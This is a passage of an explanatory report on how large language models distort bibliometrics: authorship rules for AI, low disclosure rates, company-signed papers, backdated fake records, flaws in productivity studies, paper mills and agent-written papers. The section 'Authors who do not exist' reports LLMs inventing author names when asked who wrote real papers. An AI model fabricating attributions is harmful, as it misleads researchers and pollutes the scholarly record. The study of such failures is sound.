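2. Being accountable means answering questions about the work, declaring conflicts of interest, agreeing to a licence and bearing the consequences if something is wrong.
3. A program can do none of these things.

A program therefore cannot be an author, however much it contributed. COPE calls AI tools "non-legal entities" for this reason, in a statement quoted in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). Journals are still adopting the rule. Yue Huairang (2026) reported in *The Paper* that the Chinese history journal *Shilin* adopted it in October 2026, and that a preprint platform for music research had gone further by forbidding authors to use AI for core theory, original views or main conclusions.

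Hardly anyone disputes the third premise for today's models. The debate is about the first, which links credit to accountability. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher in computer science, requires an author to be an identifiable human being, to have made a substantial intellectual contribution and to take full responsibility for everything in the work. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reprints these criteria, and a reader's comment under that post suggests listing the AI as a co-author and letting the humans answer for its part, as they must anyway. Humans would still be accountable, but the byline would include an author who answers for nothing, which is much of what editors object to in gift authorship.

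OpenAI holds instead that a byline should honestly show how a result came about. When it announced ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science, it wrote that its system had generated the arguments, and that naming human authors would misrepresent both the system's contribution and "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". OpenAI's staff prepared the manuscripts, formalised the proofs in the Lean language so that a computer could check them, and accepted responsibility for their correctness. The ICMJE and COPE rules don't provide for people who take responsibility for a paper without claiming credit for it.

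One side asks who takes responsibility for a paper and the other asks who produced it. A single list of names has always had to show both, and it has never fully shown who produced the paper. In particle physics, collaborations settle authorship by policy. Silicon Reckoner quotes a 1988 rule for a detector at Stanford that made every physicist in the collaboration an author on its physics papers, but made the engineers authors on the first paper only. Computational Complexity's *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two professors leave their names off their own theorem to help the career of the student who wrote it up.

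Databases copy a paper's byline but not its AI-use statement, so defenders of the rule can say that the statement truthfully tells the paper's readers who produced it, but this doesn't help people who rely on the database. In a *Computational Complexity* post on AI authorship, Lance Fortnow gives a hypothetical case in which you write a paper with a student by email, with equal effort, and then discover that the student was mostly pasting your emails into ChatGPT and returning the replies. He thinks the student should come off the byline, though a solo paper would feel strange. Under fractional counting, removing the student would raise your credit from a half to one for the same work.

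### How much of the use authors disclose

He and Bu looked at 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their fields by impact factor. In January 2025 about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI: 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu found no policy at the other 1,529. By October nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. They then applied Liang's mixture model to abstracts from 2021 to mid-2025. The estimated share of AI text grew at the same pace in journals with and without a policy, and three other detection methods showed the same trend.

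He and Bu's results are weaker evidence against the policies than their paper's title suggests. Nearly all the journals that require disclosure (96.8%) allow AI for writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect AI use to fall. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so a journal that adopted one in December 2024 counts as having had it since 2021, which would hide any effect.

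Among 75,172 full texts published since 2023, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but the estimated share of AI text was by then about 40 times that rate. Two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70% of the journals had such a policy, so this is roughly what one would expect if policies made no difference. He and Bu, however, interpret it as a sign that policies may be encouraging some authors to be open.

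The true gap could be smaller or a good deal larger than 40 to 1. He and Bu report disclosure statements in the methods and acknowledgements. Elsevier asks for them in a separate section before the references, according to Nair, who writes for the editing company Enago, so the search may have missed some. The gap could be larger because the mixture model estimates a share of text, not of papers. If 52% of papers had LLM help, as Holzwarth and colleagues estimated for biomedicine in 2024, the ratio would be about 120 to 1.

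Asking every author about AI use produces more disclosures, though still not many. In research letters to *JAMA*, Roy Perlis and colleagues reported that 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network journals between August 2023 and October 2025 disclosed AI use, and Sara Schroter and colleagues found 5.7% among some 25,000 submissions to BMJ journals in 2024. Submitted manuscripts differ from published papers, but even the BMJ rate is only about a ninth of that 52%. Abrishami reports a higher rate, 17%, for biology preprints in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

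Some authors who don't disclose AI use are following the rules. Publishers often exempt "light editing", though Glynn, whom Bradford interviewed for *The Scientist*, objects that nobody can say where light editing ends. Other authors don't know the rules, or fear that reviewers will think less of work done with AI. Research cited by He and Bu found such a penalty. An author who discloses nothing may therefore have used no AI, used it in a way the journal exempts, or used it in a way that required disclosure.

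For a bibliometrician the difficulty comes down to one equation with two unknowns:

share of papers stating AI use = share of papers using AI × share of users who say so

Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that only 4% did so in April 2026. That rise would occur if authors used AI for 8% of papers in April and 50% in August and disclosed it half the time. It would also occur if they used AI for 80% of papers in both months and disclosed it 5% of the time in April and 31% in August. AI got much better at mathematics in 2026, so use surely grew, but disclosures alone can't show by how much. They do give a lower bound on use, because few people would claim AI help they didn't have.

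### Mathematics

The share of AI users who disclose their use can change very easily, as Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University found by accident. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes checking all 152 new preprints in classical analysis and representation theory from one week in September 2026. He found no statement about AI in 85 of them. In 53, the authors said they had used AI for the mathematics itself, in eight they said they had used it only for things like language or figures, and in six they said they had not used it. He then emailed the authors individually, and several promised to add a statement when they revised their papers. Springer has told the editorial board of a journal he serves that statements will become mandatory for new submissions by the end of the year, which would raise the disclosed share again even if AI use did not increase.

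By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, as Quanta Magazine reported that month in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* Yet the vocabulary of mathematics papers has changed less than that of any other field. Both can be true because an LLM that finds a proof leaves no marker words if a person writes it up. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals should demand detailed statements and opens with one of its own, which says that Kretschmer used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts and to help generate the bibliography, and wrote all the text himself. Counting marker words would miss this use, although it affects the references that citation counts are based on.

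Mathematicians also disagree about the byline. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and thousands of mathematicians signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Physicists have tried something else again. Four theorists worked with ChatGPT on a problem about gluons, the particles that bind quarks. The model proposed the answer, as the Harvard Gazette (2026) reported, and the group spent a week checking the calculations by hand. Their preprint had a fifth author, the OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil, whom the physicists included "on behalf of" ChatGPT, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, in *What does generative AI mean for science?*

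The table shows how these conventions affect one paper, for which a mathematician chose the problem, a model found the proof, and the mathematician checked it.

| Byline | Mathematician's papers, full counting | Mathematician's papers, fractional counting | Remaining credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematician, with an AI-use statement | 1 | 1 | None |
| The mathematician and "Claude" | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 to a model |
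| The mathematician and a company employee | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 to the employee |
| "OpenAI" | 0 | 0 | 1 to a company |

The Leiden convention keeps papers per person easy to count, but the count includes work done by the model. Scientific American describes two preprints from the same day in 2026 that proved the same result in quantum cryptography. One was by a graduate student at MIT and the other by two professors in California. A database shows two independent discoveries by three people, although the disclosure statements in both preprints credit GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas.

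Papers signed by a company count toward no individual's output, and a large batch of them can distort institutional counts. In October 2026 a headline on ScienceNet, a Chinese science news site, reported that OpenAI had released 700 mathematics papers at once. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* links to proofs from OpenAI's 6 October release as preprints on GitHub, a code-sharing site that curated indexes don't cover. OpenAI would therefore get no credit for them in the Web of Science, while a more inclusive index that picked them up could make the company look like a large mathematics department. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also appeared outside the journals. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes it as four pages on an Anthropic mathematician's personal website, with 17 million lines of Lean code.

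Fortnow thinks OpenAI should follow the example of the ATLAS collaboration, whose paper confirming the Higgs boson names the collaboration in the byline and lists nearly three thousand people at the end. For the October release, full counting would have credited each person on such a list with 700 papers. Fortnow also thinks that once the public can use a model, it is only a tool and its makers no longer need to be authors. The company's name would then disappear from bylines when the model became public, even though the model's contribution to the work had not changed.

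When a byline includes "Claude", a database lists an author who is not a person. Anyone computing papers per person would have to know to remove it and decide whether to reassign its share of the credit to the human co-authors. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) avoids the byline by proposing that evaluators subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a human did it by hand. This would be hard to turn into an indicator, because somebody would have to read each paper and the result would change with every new model.

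### Authors who do not exist

LLMs also invent authors. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked models who wrote particular papers. For single-author papers, the models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were fabricated. For some ethnic groups, the fabricated names were also less varied than real authors' names.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, used the narrow range of names that models invent to look for fake papers. Their "ghosts" are people who don't exist, not real contributors left off a byline. They gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sets of 30 prompts asking for fictional experts, singly or in groups, and counted the names. When asked for one expert, Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, gave the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers. When asked for two, it paired her with Marcus Chen in 23%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the name Aris Thorne 93% of the time. Later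 Claude models produced the Vasquez and Chen pair much less often.

They next searched for these names on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers. Some of the suspect papers listed journals, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, whose titles have no exact match in Crossref. A search for the two titles on Zenodo, a CERN repository that gives uploaded work a DOI, returned 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 listed publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but DataCite, the registration agency, had logged 99% of their DOIs in March or April 2026. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, although the search had not included her name.

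The backdating is beyond doubt, because depositors enter the publication date but can't change the registration time. It is less certain that all the authors are fictitious. Vasquez is on only 5% of the records, and the other frequent names were not ones the models had tended to generate in the tests. Both titles also have working websites that publish PDFs, so a few names might belong to real people who paid to appear there. Brzozowski and Chung concede that some names they took to be invented may be real. However, they searched only one repository for two titles, so there could be many more such records elsewhere.

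By May 2026 the search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 records, though any database that collects DataCite records could include them. They would add little or nothing to a real researcher's count, but they would put text from 2026 into the years 2020 to 2023, some of which the pre-LLM baseline relies on. They are far too few to shift a baseline built on millions of papers, but researchers who date texts by the claimed year of publication would not notice if there were more. Some invented co-authors appear beside the name of someone who may benefit. One ResearchGate profile, verified through an email address at a Nigerian university, listed 35 papers on subjects from software security to agricultural extension, with Vasquez among the co-authors. None had been cited, so the profile's owner would benefit from a count of papers but not from a count of citations.

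### Fields for AI contributions

Databases could hold AI contributions as data if publishers supplied them in a standard form, and parts of such a form already exist. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), which the American standards organisation NISO maintains, lists 14 roles, such as conceptualization, formal analysis and writing the original draft. ACM recommends it for describing what people in the acknowledgements did. The roles are meant for people, however, and there is none for formal analysis done by a model. Crossref's deposit format has long allowed a contributor to be either a person or an organisation, so "OpenAI" fits, but "Claude" would have to be entered incorrectly as one or the other. Publishers can also attach labelled statements to a Crossref record, which could include a statement on AI use, but an analyst would have to reconcile the labels and wording of different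 publishers.

Mathematicians have proposed what a better disclosure field might contain. Guo wants authors to disclose AI use by function (literature retrieval, counterexample search, proof repair, drafting and so on) rather than by product. De Bie wants them to name the model, the theorem or section it helped with, and what it did there, and to declare any funding or priority access from an AI company. Guo's categories would be easier to compare over time, because product names go out of date within months. De Bie also asks people who used no AI to say so. A compulsory field with "none" as an option would remove much of the ambiguity in his own sample, where 85 papers had no statement about AI use and only six had a statement that none was used.

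With such a field, analysts could distinguish AI use for proof search from AI use for grammar correction without downloading PDFs, and could exclude models and companies when counting papers per person. The field would not make authors more candid. JAMA Network journals already require authors to say whether they used AI, and 3.3% of manuscripts disclosed it. The field also would not stop people from inventing authors, since depositors typed the false journals and dates on Zenodo into ordinary metadata fields. Brzozowski and Chung could prove the backdating only because DataCite's server automatically records the time of registration.

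## Publication counts as a measure of output

A publication count can measure output only if papers take work to produce, and whoever put 1,655 backdated papers on Zenodo evidently did very little work. LLMs also reduce the work of writing ordinary papers, which can raise a researcher's count in three ways. Researchers may use the time they save to do more studies, they may write up the same research faster or split it into more papers, or they may publish papers with hardly any research behind them. A university that rewards research by counting papers would want to reward only the extra studies, but a database records the extra papers in all three cases.

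Suppose a laboratory finishes one study a month and needs three months to write it up. If an LLM cuts the writing to one month, two papers come out early, so the laboratory publishes 14 papers that year and then returns to 12 a year. If the laboratory instead splits every study into two papers, it publishes 24 a year from then on. It has done no more research in either case.

### Preprint output before and after adoption

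In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tried to measure how much more people publish once they use an LLM. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology).

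Kusumegi and colleagues tracked the monthly output of 168,553 authors, leaving out the core fields of AI research, which were growing quickly for other reasons. To find the LLM users, they fitted a mixture model like Liang's to each abstract, using GPT-3.5 rewrites of abstracts from before 2023 as the sample of LLM text. The model estimates how much of an abstract an LLM wrote. They counted an author as an LLM user from the month of the author's first flagged preprint onward. They then compared the change in LLM users' output after that month with the change for similar authors who had no flagged preprint.

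| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All LLM users | +36.2% | +52.9% | +59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | +37.7% | +89.3% | +88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | +23.7% | +40.0% | +46.2% |

The larger gains for scholars with Asian names fit the idea that LLMs save the most work for people who write in a second language. But these are counts of preprints, which don't have to pass peer review. Among the flagged preprints, those with more complex writing were also less likely to be published in a journal, the reverse of the usual pattern.

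The figures also use full counting, which credits each co-author with a whole paper, so they are a weaker measure of the total number of papers than they seem. If two researchers who each wrote one paper put both names on both papers, each gets credit for two, but there are still only two papers. The detector also can't identify which co-author used the LLM, so everyone listed on a flagged paper is counted as an LLM user.

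### How the adoption date creates part of the rise

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected to dating adoption from the author's own papers. Their argument works even for a useless detector that flags papers at random, each with probability p. A month in which an author posts n papers contains at least one flagged paper with probability

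1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper has a 20% chance of being flagged, a month with one paper has a 20% chance of containing a flagged paper, and a month with three has a 49% chance. The first flag therefore tends to come in a busy month. Adoption is dated from the first flag, so the month before it has no flagged papers and tends to be quiet. Later months are not selected this way, so their output is average.

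Kusumegi and colleagues used the month before adoption as the point of comparison. If an author's papers arrive independently at a steady average rate, that month averages only 1 − p of the usual output, and the apparent rise afterwards is

1 ÷ (1 − p) − 1

An author who has always averaged one paper a month would seem to go from 0.8 to 1.0, a gain of 25%. Comparison with authors who never had a flagged paper doesn't correct for this, because the same condition, having no flagged papers, holds for them in every month and their output looks flat. A perfect detector would not help either. The share of papers flagged would then be the true share of LLM-assisted papers, but output in the month before the first one would still be unusually low.

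Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose productivity never changed, and the original analysis's method found a significant rise in 99.8% of cases. On real arXiv data, their reconstruction of that analysis gave a rise of 43% (converted from its logarithmic scale). Flagging papers for containing "data", "paper" or "find" instead gave 45%. Random flags gave 35% on average, and applying the LLM detector to 2020–2022, before ChatGPT existed, gave 12%.

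Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the mechanism is real but replied that it explains only part of the rise. They objected that the meaningless flags used in the tests tend to pick out the same prolific authors as the real detector, so if LLMs do raise output, the tests pick up some of the real effect. They also objected that the size of the spurious rise depends on how many papers get flagged, and the meaningless flags didn't match the detector's rate. They therefore flagged papers at random at the detector's rate of 14.7%, and also tried comparisons that avoid the quiet month or have it on both sides.

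| Comparison | Rise in output | With a stricter detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original result for arXiv | 36% | |
| Rise beyond that from random flags at the same rate | 13% | 20% |
| Authors flagged in 2023, first half of 2024 against first half of 2022 | 17% | 25% |
| LLM users against a control group that includes people who adopted later | 7% | |

The 7% is a deliberately low estimate of the association. People who adopted later also have a quiet month before their first flag, so the spurious rise cancels out. But any real gains they made after adopting also shrink the difference. The 17% may be too high because it has no control group and includes any general growth in preprints between 2022 and 2024. The same comparisons on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise.

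Renault's formula supports a similar conclusion. With 14.7% of papers flagged, it gives a spurious rise of 17%, about half of the published arXiv figure of 36%. Tests on real data found a larger spurious rise, perhaps because papers come in bursts, which lowers output further in the month before a flag, or because of the overlap that Kusumegi and colleagues describe. An association between LLM use and output remains, but the published figure overstates it.

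The association also doesn't prove that LLMs caused the extra papers. A researcher with three finished studies to write up has more reason to try an LLM than one with none. Kusumegi and colleagues claim only that the association is positive, not that it has a particular size. The data also stop a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, so some of the rise may be papers that would otherwise have come out later.

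### Papers that passed peer review

The number of preprints might rise without more papers getting into journals. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, therefore counted peer-reviewed articles in Scopus by researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences. They classed researchers as LLM-assisted writers if LLM marker words made up a larger share of their titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022. They then paired each of the 53,709 assisted writers with a similar researcher whose share had not risen. In the latest version, from October 2026, the assisted writers published 19% more than their counterparts in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025.

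This design doesn't date anyone's adoption, so a quiet month can't distort it, but the classification still depends on output. Suppose three in ten abstracts now contain a marker word, whoever wrote them. A researcher who published one paper after ChatGPT's release then has a 30% chance of having a marker word in an abstract, and a researcher who published five has an 83% chance. People who became more productive for any reason are therefore more likely to be classified as assisted. Matching can't prevent this, because it equalises only output from before 2023. Filimonovic and colleagues tried other definitions, which gave estimates between 52% and 88% for 2025, but those definitions also rely on what people published after 2022. The growth from 19% to 72% is hard to interpret for the same reason, as marker words became more common each year.

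The results on journals are more useful for telling research from padding. The average rank of an assisted writer's journals rose by about 1%, whereas it should have fallen if the extra papers were mostly worthless. In a typical year the best placement improved by 5% and the worst fell by 3%, but the fall disappeared after adjusting for the wider spread of placements among people with more papers. A journal's rank is a rough guide to the quality of one article, but these results are some evidence that people are finishing more publishable work.

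Writers who used generative AI also published more papers alone, perhaps because some no longer needed a colleague to help with the English. Fractional counting divides the credit for a paper equally among its authors, so a researcher who publishes alone instead of with one coauthor gets twice the credit for the paper.

The effect appears smaller in biomedicine. Liu and colleagues compared the same scientists' output in 2021–2022 and 2023–2024 and found a slight fall in average productivity, possibly because the pandemic's burst of papers had ended. Scientists whose share of AI-generated sentences rose by ten percentage points more than others' gained about a quarter of a paper as first authors and a third of a paper as corresponding authors.

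### AI as a research method

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report a much larger difference in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.84 times as many citations and become research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. As a group, though, their papers cover a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers do.

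These figures cover papers that use AI as a research method, such as a neural network that predicts the structure of a protein, not papers written with LLMs. Hao and colleagues searched 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, excluding computer science and mathematics, and found 310,957 (0.75%) that used AI in this way. Most of that period was one of conventional machine learning, and the analysis of generative AI is preliminary. If an AI method lets a group analyse data that it could not analyse before, the extra papers do contain extra research.

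The comparison between AI users and non-users is biased because papers are the only evidence of who uses AI, and researchers who publish more have more chances to show it. If half the researchers in a field publish one paper each, half publish nine, and 1% of papers use AI at random, the researchers with at least one AI paper will average 8.2 papers and the others 4.8. The AI users will seem 1.7 times as productive even though AI had no effect on anyone's output. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained among scientists who had started from similar positions, but the more prolific of them would still be more likely to have an AI paper, so some of the threefold difference must come from this bias.

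### Formulaic papers from open health data

All of these studies estimate gains for whole populations of authors. Papers with little research behind them are easiest to see in one area of medicine, where many people analyse the same public data in the same way. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people in the United States every two years, and anyone can download the results. A formulaic paper reports an association between one factor, such as vitamin D in the blood, and one condition, such as depression. Free programs can fetch and prepare the data, and an LLM can write the analysis code and the text.

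The supply of such papers is almost unlimited. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, listed 217 factors and 162 outcomes, which can be combined in 35,154 ways before anyone varies the years or the age groups. Many of the resulting findings will be false. By the usual standard for statistical significance, a factor unrelated to depression still has a one in twenty chance of seeming related. NHANES has over 700 variables, so about 35 would seem related even if none were. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 28 papers that each linked a single factor to depression. Only 13 of the links were still significant after they corrected for chance findings across all 28.

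Suchak and colleagues counted an average of four such single-factor papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The surge began before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so LLMs can't have started it, though they may well have sped it up. The papers appeared in 147 journals with an average impact factor of 3.6, so counting only papers in journals that have an impact factor would not help much.

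Some groups publish effectively the same study. Maupin and colleagues checked 3,465 papers and found that 411 (12%) analysed the same factor and outcome in the same national population as another paper. The number of these papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while NHANES papers as a whole only doubled. Six papers in a single year linked the same dietary score to chronic kidney disease. The repetition also affects citation counts. Three papers reported a simple link between vitamin D and depression, and a more careful paper found that the link disappeared after allowing for diet and access to food. In Google Scholar, the three had 30 citations and the more careful paper had two.

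Maupin and colleagues tested whether existing checks would catch AI rewrites by having LLMs rewrite published papers with slightly different data. Each rewrite took about two hours, and the plagiarism software that publishers use did not flag any of them. The test shows that the method is easy, but not that the 411 papers were produced this way. Some authors may not have known about the others' work, since many submitted at nearly the same time.

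The best count for 2025 comes from *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026), which searched OpenAlex for papers mentioning any of 36 health datasets and forecast each dataset's later counts from its growth in 2014–2022. Nine datasets, including NHANES and the UK Biobank, exceeded their forecast ranges. Papers mentioning these nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than forecast. Papers mentioning genomics, the control, grew by a factor of only 1.4.

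The 11,577 papers are the excess over a forecast trend, and there is no way of knowing how many of them are bad. Spick and colleagues counted only the datasets that had exceeded their forecasts, and some of the growth must be sound research on data that more people had discovered. They inferred mass production from the speed of the growth, the shift in the countries it came from and the growing similarity of titles, and did not measure AI use. In papers on CDC WONDER, a US mortality database, the share of titles containing the word "trends" rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. The excess is about 1% or less of all biomedical papers, which number over a million a year, but in a field like nutritional epidemiology it could change who counts as productive.

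### Paper mills

Spick and colleagues attribute much of this growth to paper mills. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill papers over 20 years, an average of about 20,000 a year.

Paper mills could mass-produce papers without LLMs. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* describes how mills probably relied on templates of ready-made sentences in which only the technical terms changed. The publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected papers from its Hindawi journals over two years and closed 19 of the journals. Retraction doesn't necessarily correct a publication count, since a database may still list the paper.

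Paper mills can use an LLM to generate fresh wording for each paper instead of reusing a template, so they can produce more papers that are harder to recognise. How many more is unknown, because every figure for mills counts suspected cases. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, who studied CDC WONDER papers in *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, stress that mills vary in what they sell and to whom, although demand from China has had most of the attention.

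Letters to journals take even less work to produce, because they need no data. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* reports an analysis in *Science* that found a 376% increase in the number of authors who published ten or more letters in the first year they published any. These letters would appear on a profile page that lists everything a person has published, but not in a count restricted to articles and reviews.

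### Papers written by AI agents

AI agents, LLM-based programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, can now write a whole paper. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference, accepted only research conducted and written primarily by AI agents. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) calls it the first conference at which agents were both the main authors and reviewers, with humans as co-authors and additional reviewers. *Science or Slop?* (2026) counts 247 submissions with AI as the primary author, 178 of them in computer and data sciences, where an agent can run an experiment without a laboratory. According to *The Denario project* (2025), the conference accepted 48 papers, but only five were fully AI-generated, one of them written by the project's own system.

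*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the Fully Automated Research System, which generated 166 complete papers on 67 topics in AI. Reviewers scored 140 of them on the scale of the machine learning conference ICLR, where 6 means slightly above the bar for acceptance. The average score was 3.17, and 11.4% of the 140 reached 6. In a separate test, agents wrote full manuscripts about two research problems without solving the main part of either.

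These numbers are tiny compared with the whole literature, but they cover only people who announced what they were doing. In a database, an AI agent's paper submitted under a human name looks like any other. An automated paper can still contain substantial research. The number of computer-checked mathematics papers from OpenAI, for example, is a fair measure of the results produced, though a poor measure of the effort anyone put in.

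Journals still limit how many manuscripts become publications, so the effect appears first in submissions. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the journal *Organization Science* which found that submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release and that much of the increase came from manuscripts a detector rated as heavily AI-assisted. They also cite an estimate that yearly growth in submissions to ICLR rose from 25% to 59%, although interest in AI was growing at the same time.

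### What uneven adoption does to shares

LLMs would not distort comparisons of publication counts if they raised everyone's output by the same proportion, but they do when some people gain more than others. Suppose two institutions each publish 100 papers a year. Institution A's staff start using LLMs and its output rises by 36%, while institution B's stays the same. A's share of their combined output then rises from 50% to about 58%, and B's falls to about 42%.

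A's share = 136 ÷ (136 + 100) = 57.6%

B's share has fallen to 42.4% even though it published the same number of papers as before, and the example does not specify any change in the amount of research either institution did.

Analysts often adjust for general growth by dividing each institution's output by the average. Before the change, A and B both scored 1.00. The average is now 118, so A scores 136 ÷ 118 = 1.15 and B scores 100 ÷ 118 = 0.85. If both had gained 36%, the average would be 136 and both would score 1.00 again. The division removes growth that all institutions share, but A's output is still 1.36 times B's.

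The size of the shift depends on the estimate used. A's share would be 53.9% with the 17% from Kusumegi and colleagues' before-and-after comparison, and 51.7% with their low estimate of 7%. A whole institution would also gain less than its LLM users do, because some staff don't use LLMs and a paper by two colleagues counts once in the institution's total.

Countries differ in how many researchers use LLMs and in how much those researchers seem to gain. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated LLM assistance in biomedical papers for 2025 at 28% for the UK and 82% for China. The table compares two invented countries with 100 papers each, in which 80% and 30% of authors adopt LLMs.

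| Assumed gain among LLM users | Papers, country with 80% adoption | Papers, country with 30% adoption | Share of the first country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% in both | 105.6 | 102.1 | 50.8% |
| 36% in both | 128.8 | 110.8 | 53.8% |
| 89% in the first, 40% in the second | 171.2 | 112.0 | 60.5% |

The last row uses the bioRxiv gains for authors with Asian names in Asia and Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, which the dating problem inflates. The true effect on most country comparisons is probably closer to the first two rows. Bekkerman and colleagues found that paper counts grew faster after 2022 in computer science and physics, which they associate with LLMs. They also found a jump in health and life science papers in 2023, most visible in Asia, but think it was more probably a recovery from the pandemic.

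Countries' shares of formulaic health research have already shifted substantially. Across the nine datasets, China's share of papers rose from 27% in 2022 to 45% in 2025, while the US share fell from 25% to 19%. American output still more than doubled, with 2,408 more papers a year, and nearly half of these used a single commercial collection of patient records, TriNetX.

Changes in database coverage can also shift countries' shares of publications. *Most science is published from countries lacking in democracy* reports that Scopus grew by 7% a year between 2006 and 2024, while the journals it covered throughout grew by 3.6%. About half of the growth therefore came from changes in the set of journals. A country whose journals Scopus has recently added would gain share even if its researchers published no more than before. Restricting a comparison to a fixed set of journals removes this effect,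 but not the effect of uneven LLM use.

A shift in shares can correct an earlier error. Suppose that the two institutions each complete 100 studies a year, but A's researchers find writing in English so laborious that they publish only 74 of theirs, while B publishes all 100. A's share of the publications is 42.5%. If LLMs allow A to publish the rest, its count rises by 35% and its share becomes 50%, which matches its share of the studies. A's counts would look the same if it had instead started to split its studies or buy manuscripts. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need a record of the studies that each institution carried out, which publication databases don't contain.

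## Style, novelty and topic measures drawn from the text of papers

Publication databases usually include a paper's title and abstract. Bibliometricians compute indicators from that text, and from full papers when they can get them, to learn things that paper counts can't show.

| Measure | How analysts compute it | What they take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Length of words and sentences | How hard the text is to read |
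| Lexical diversity | Different words in a passage, divided by its length | Richness of the language |
| Promotional language | Words from a fixed list, such as "novel" and "robust", per word of text | How hard authors sell their results |
| Distance between papers | Overlap of their words or technical terms | How varied a field's subjects are |
| Novelty | Distance from the most similar earlier papers | How new the ideas are |
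| Topic maps | Clusters of terms that occur together, or of similar texts | Which topics a field has and how they change |

All of these measures rest on the assumption that a paper's wording reflects its authors and their ideas. An LLM that rewrites an abstract changes the wording but not the research, so every measure in the table can now change for reasons unrelated to the science.

### Readability and promotional language

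Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, use the Flesch Reading Ease score, a formula from 1948 that needs only two averages:

reading ease = 206.835 − 84.6 × syllables per word − 1.015 × words per sentence

A higher Flesch Reading Ease score means easier text. An abstract with 1.9 syllables per word and 25 words per sentence scores 20.7. Suppose an LLM makes five word swaps per 100 words, each adding two syllables, such as "demonstrate" for "show". The average rises to 2.0 syllables per word and the score falls to 12.3. Adding about eight words to every sentence would lower the score by the same amount.

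Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analysed 638,937 abstracts from arXiv and from medRxiv, which hosts medical preprints. They used a readability formula that expresses difficulty as a school grade. After November 2022 the yearly trend in grade level steepened by 0.54 grades in artificial intelligence, 0.36 in statistics and 0.17 in medicine. Longer words accounted for 80% to 94% of this shift towards harder prose in the three groups of arXiv papers and 54% in medRxiv. Over the same period, sentences became simpler in a way the formula does not measure, with fewer phrases nested inside one another.

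Cunningham and colleagues summarise critics of these formulas, who say that science legitimately needs long words and that counting syllables doesn't capture how easily people read. Using a different measure can also reverse the trend. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) examines abstracts from a leading machine learning conference from 1987 to 2024. The traditional formulas show falling readability, but six LLMs asked to judge the same abstracts rated them about equally readable until 2022 and much more readable afterwards. The LLMs may simply have preferred the kind of fluent prose that LLMs produce.

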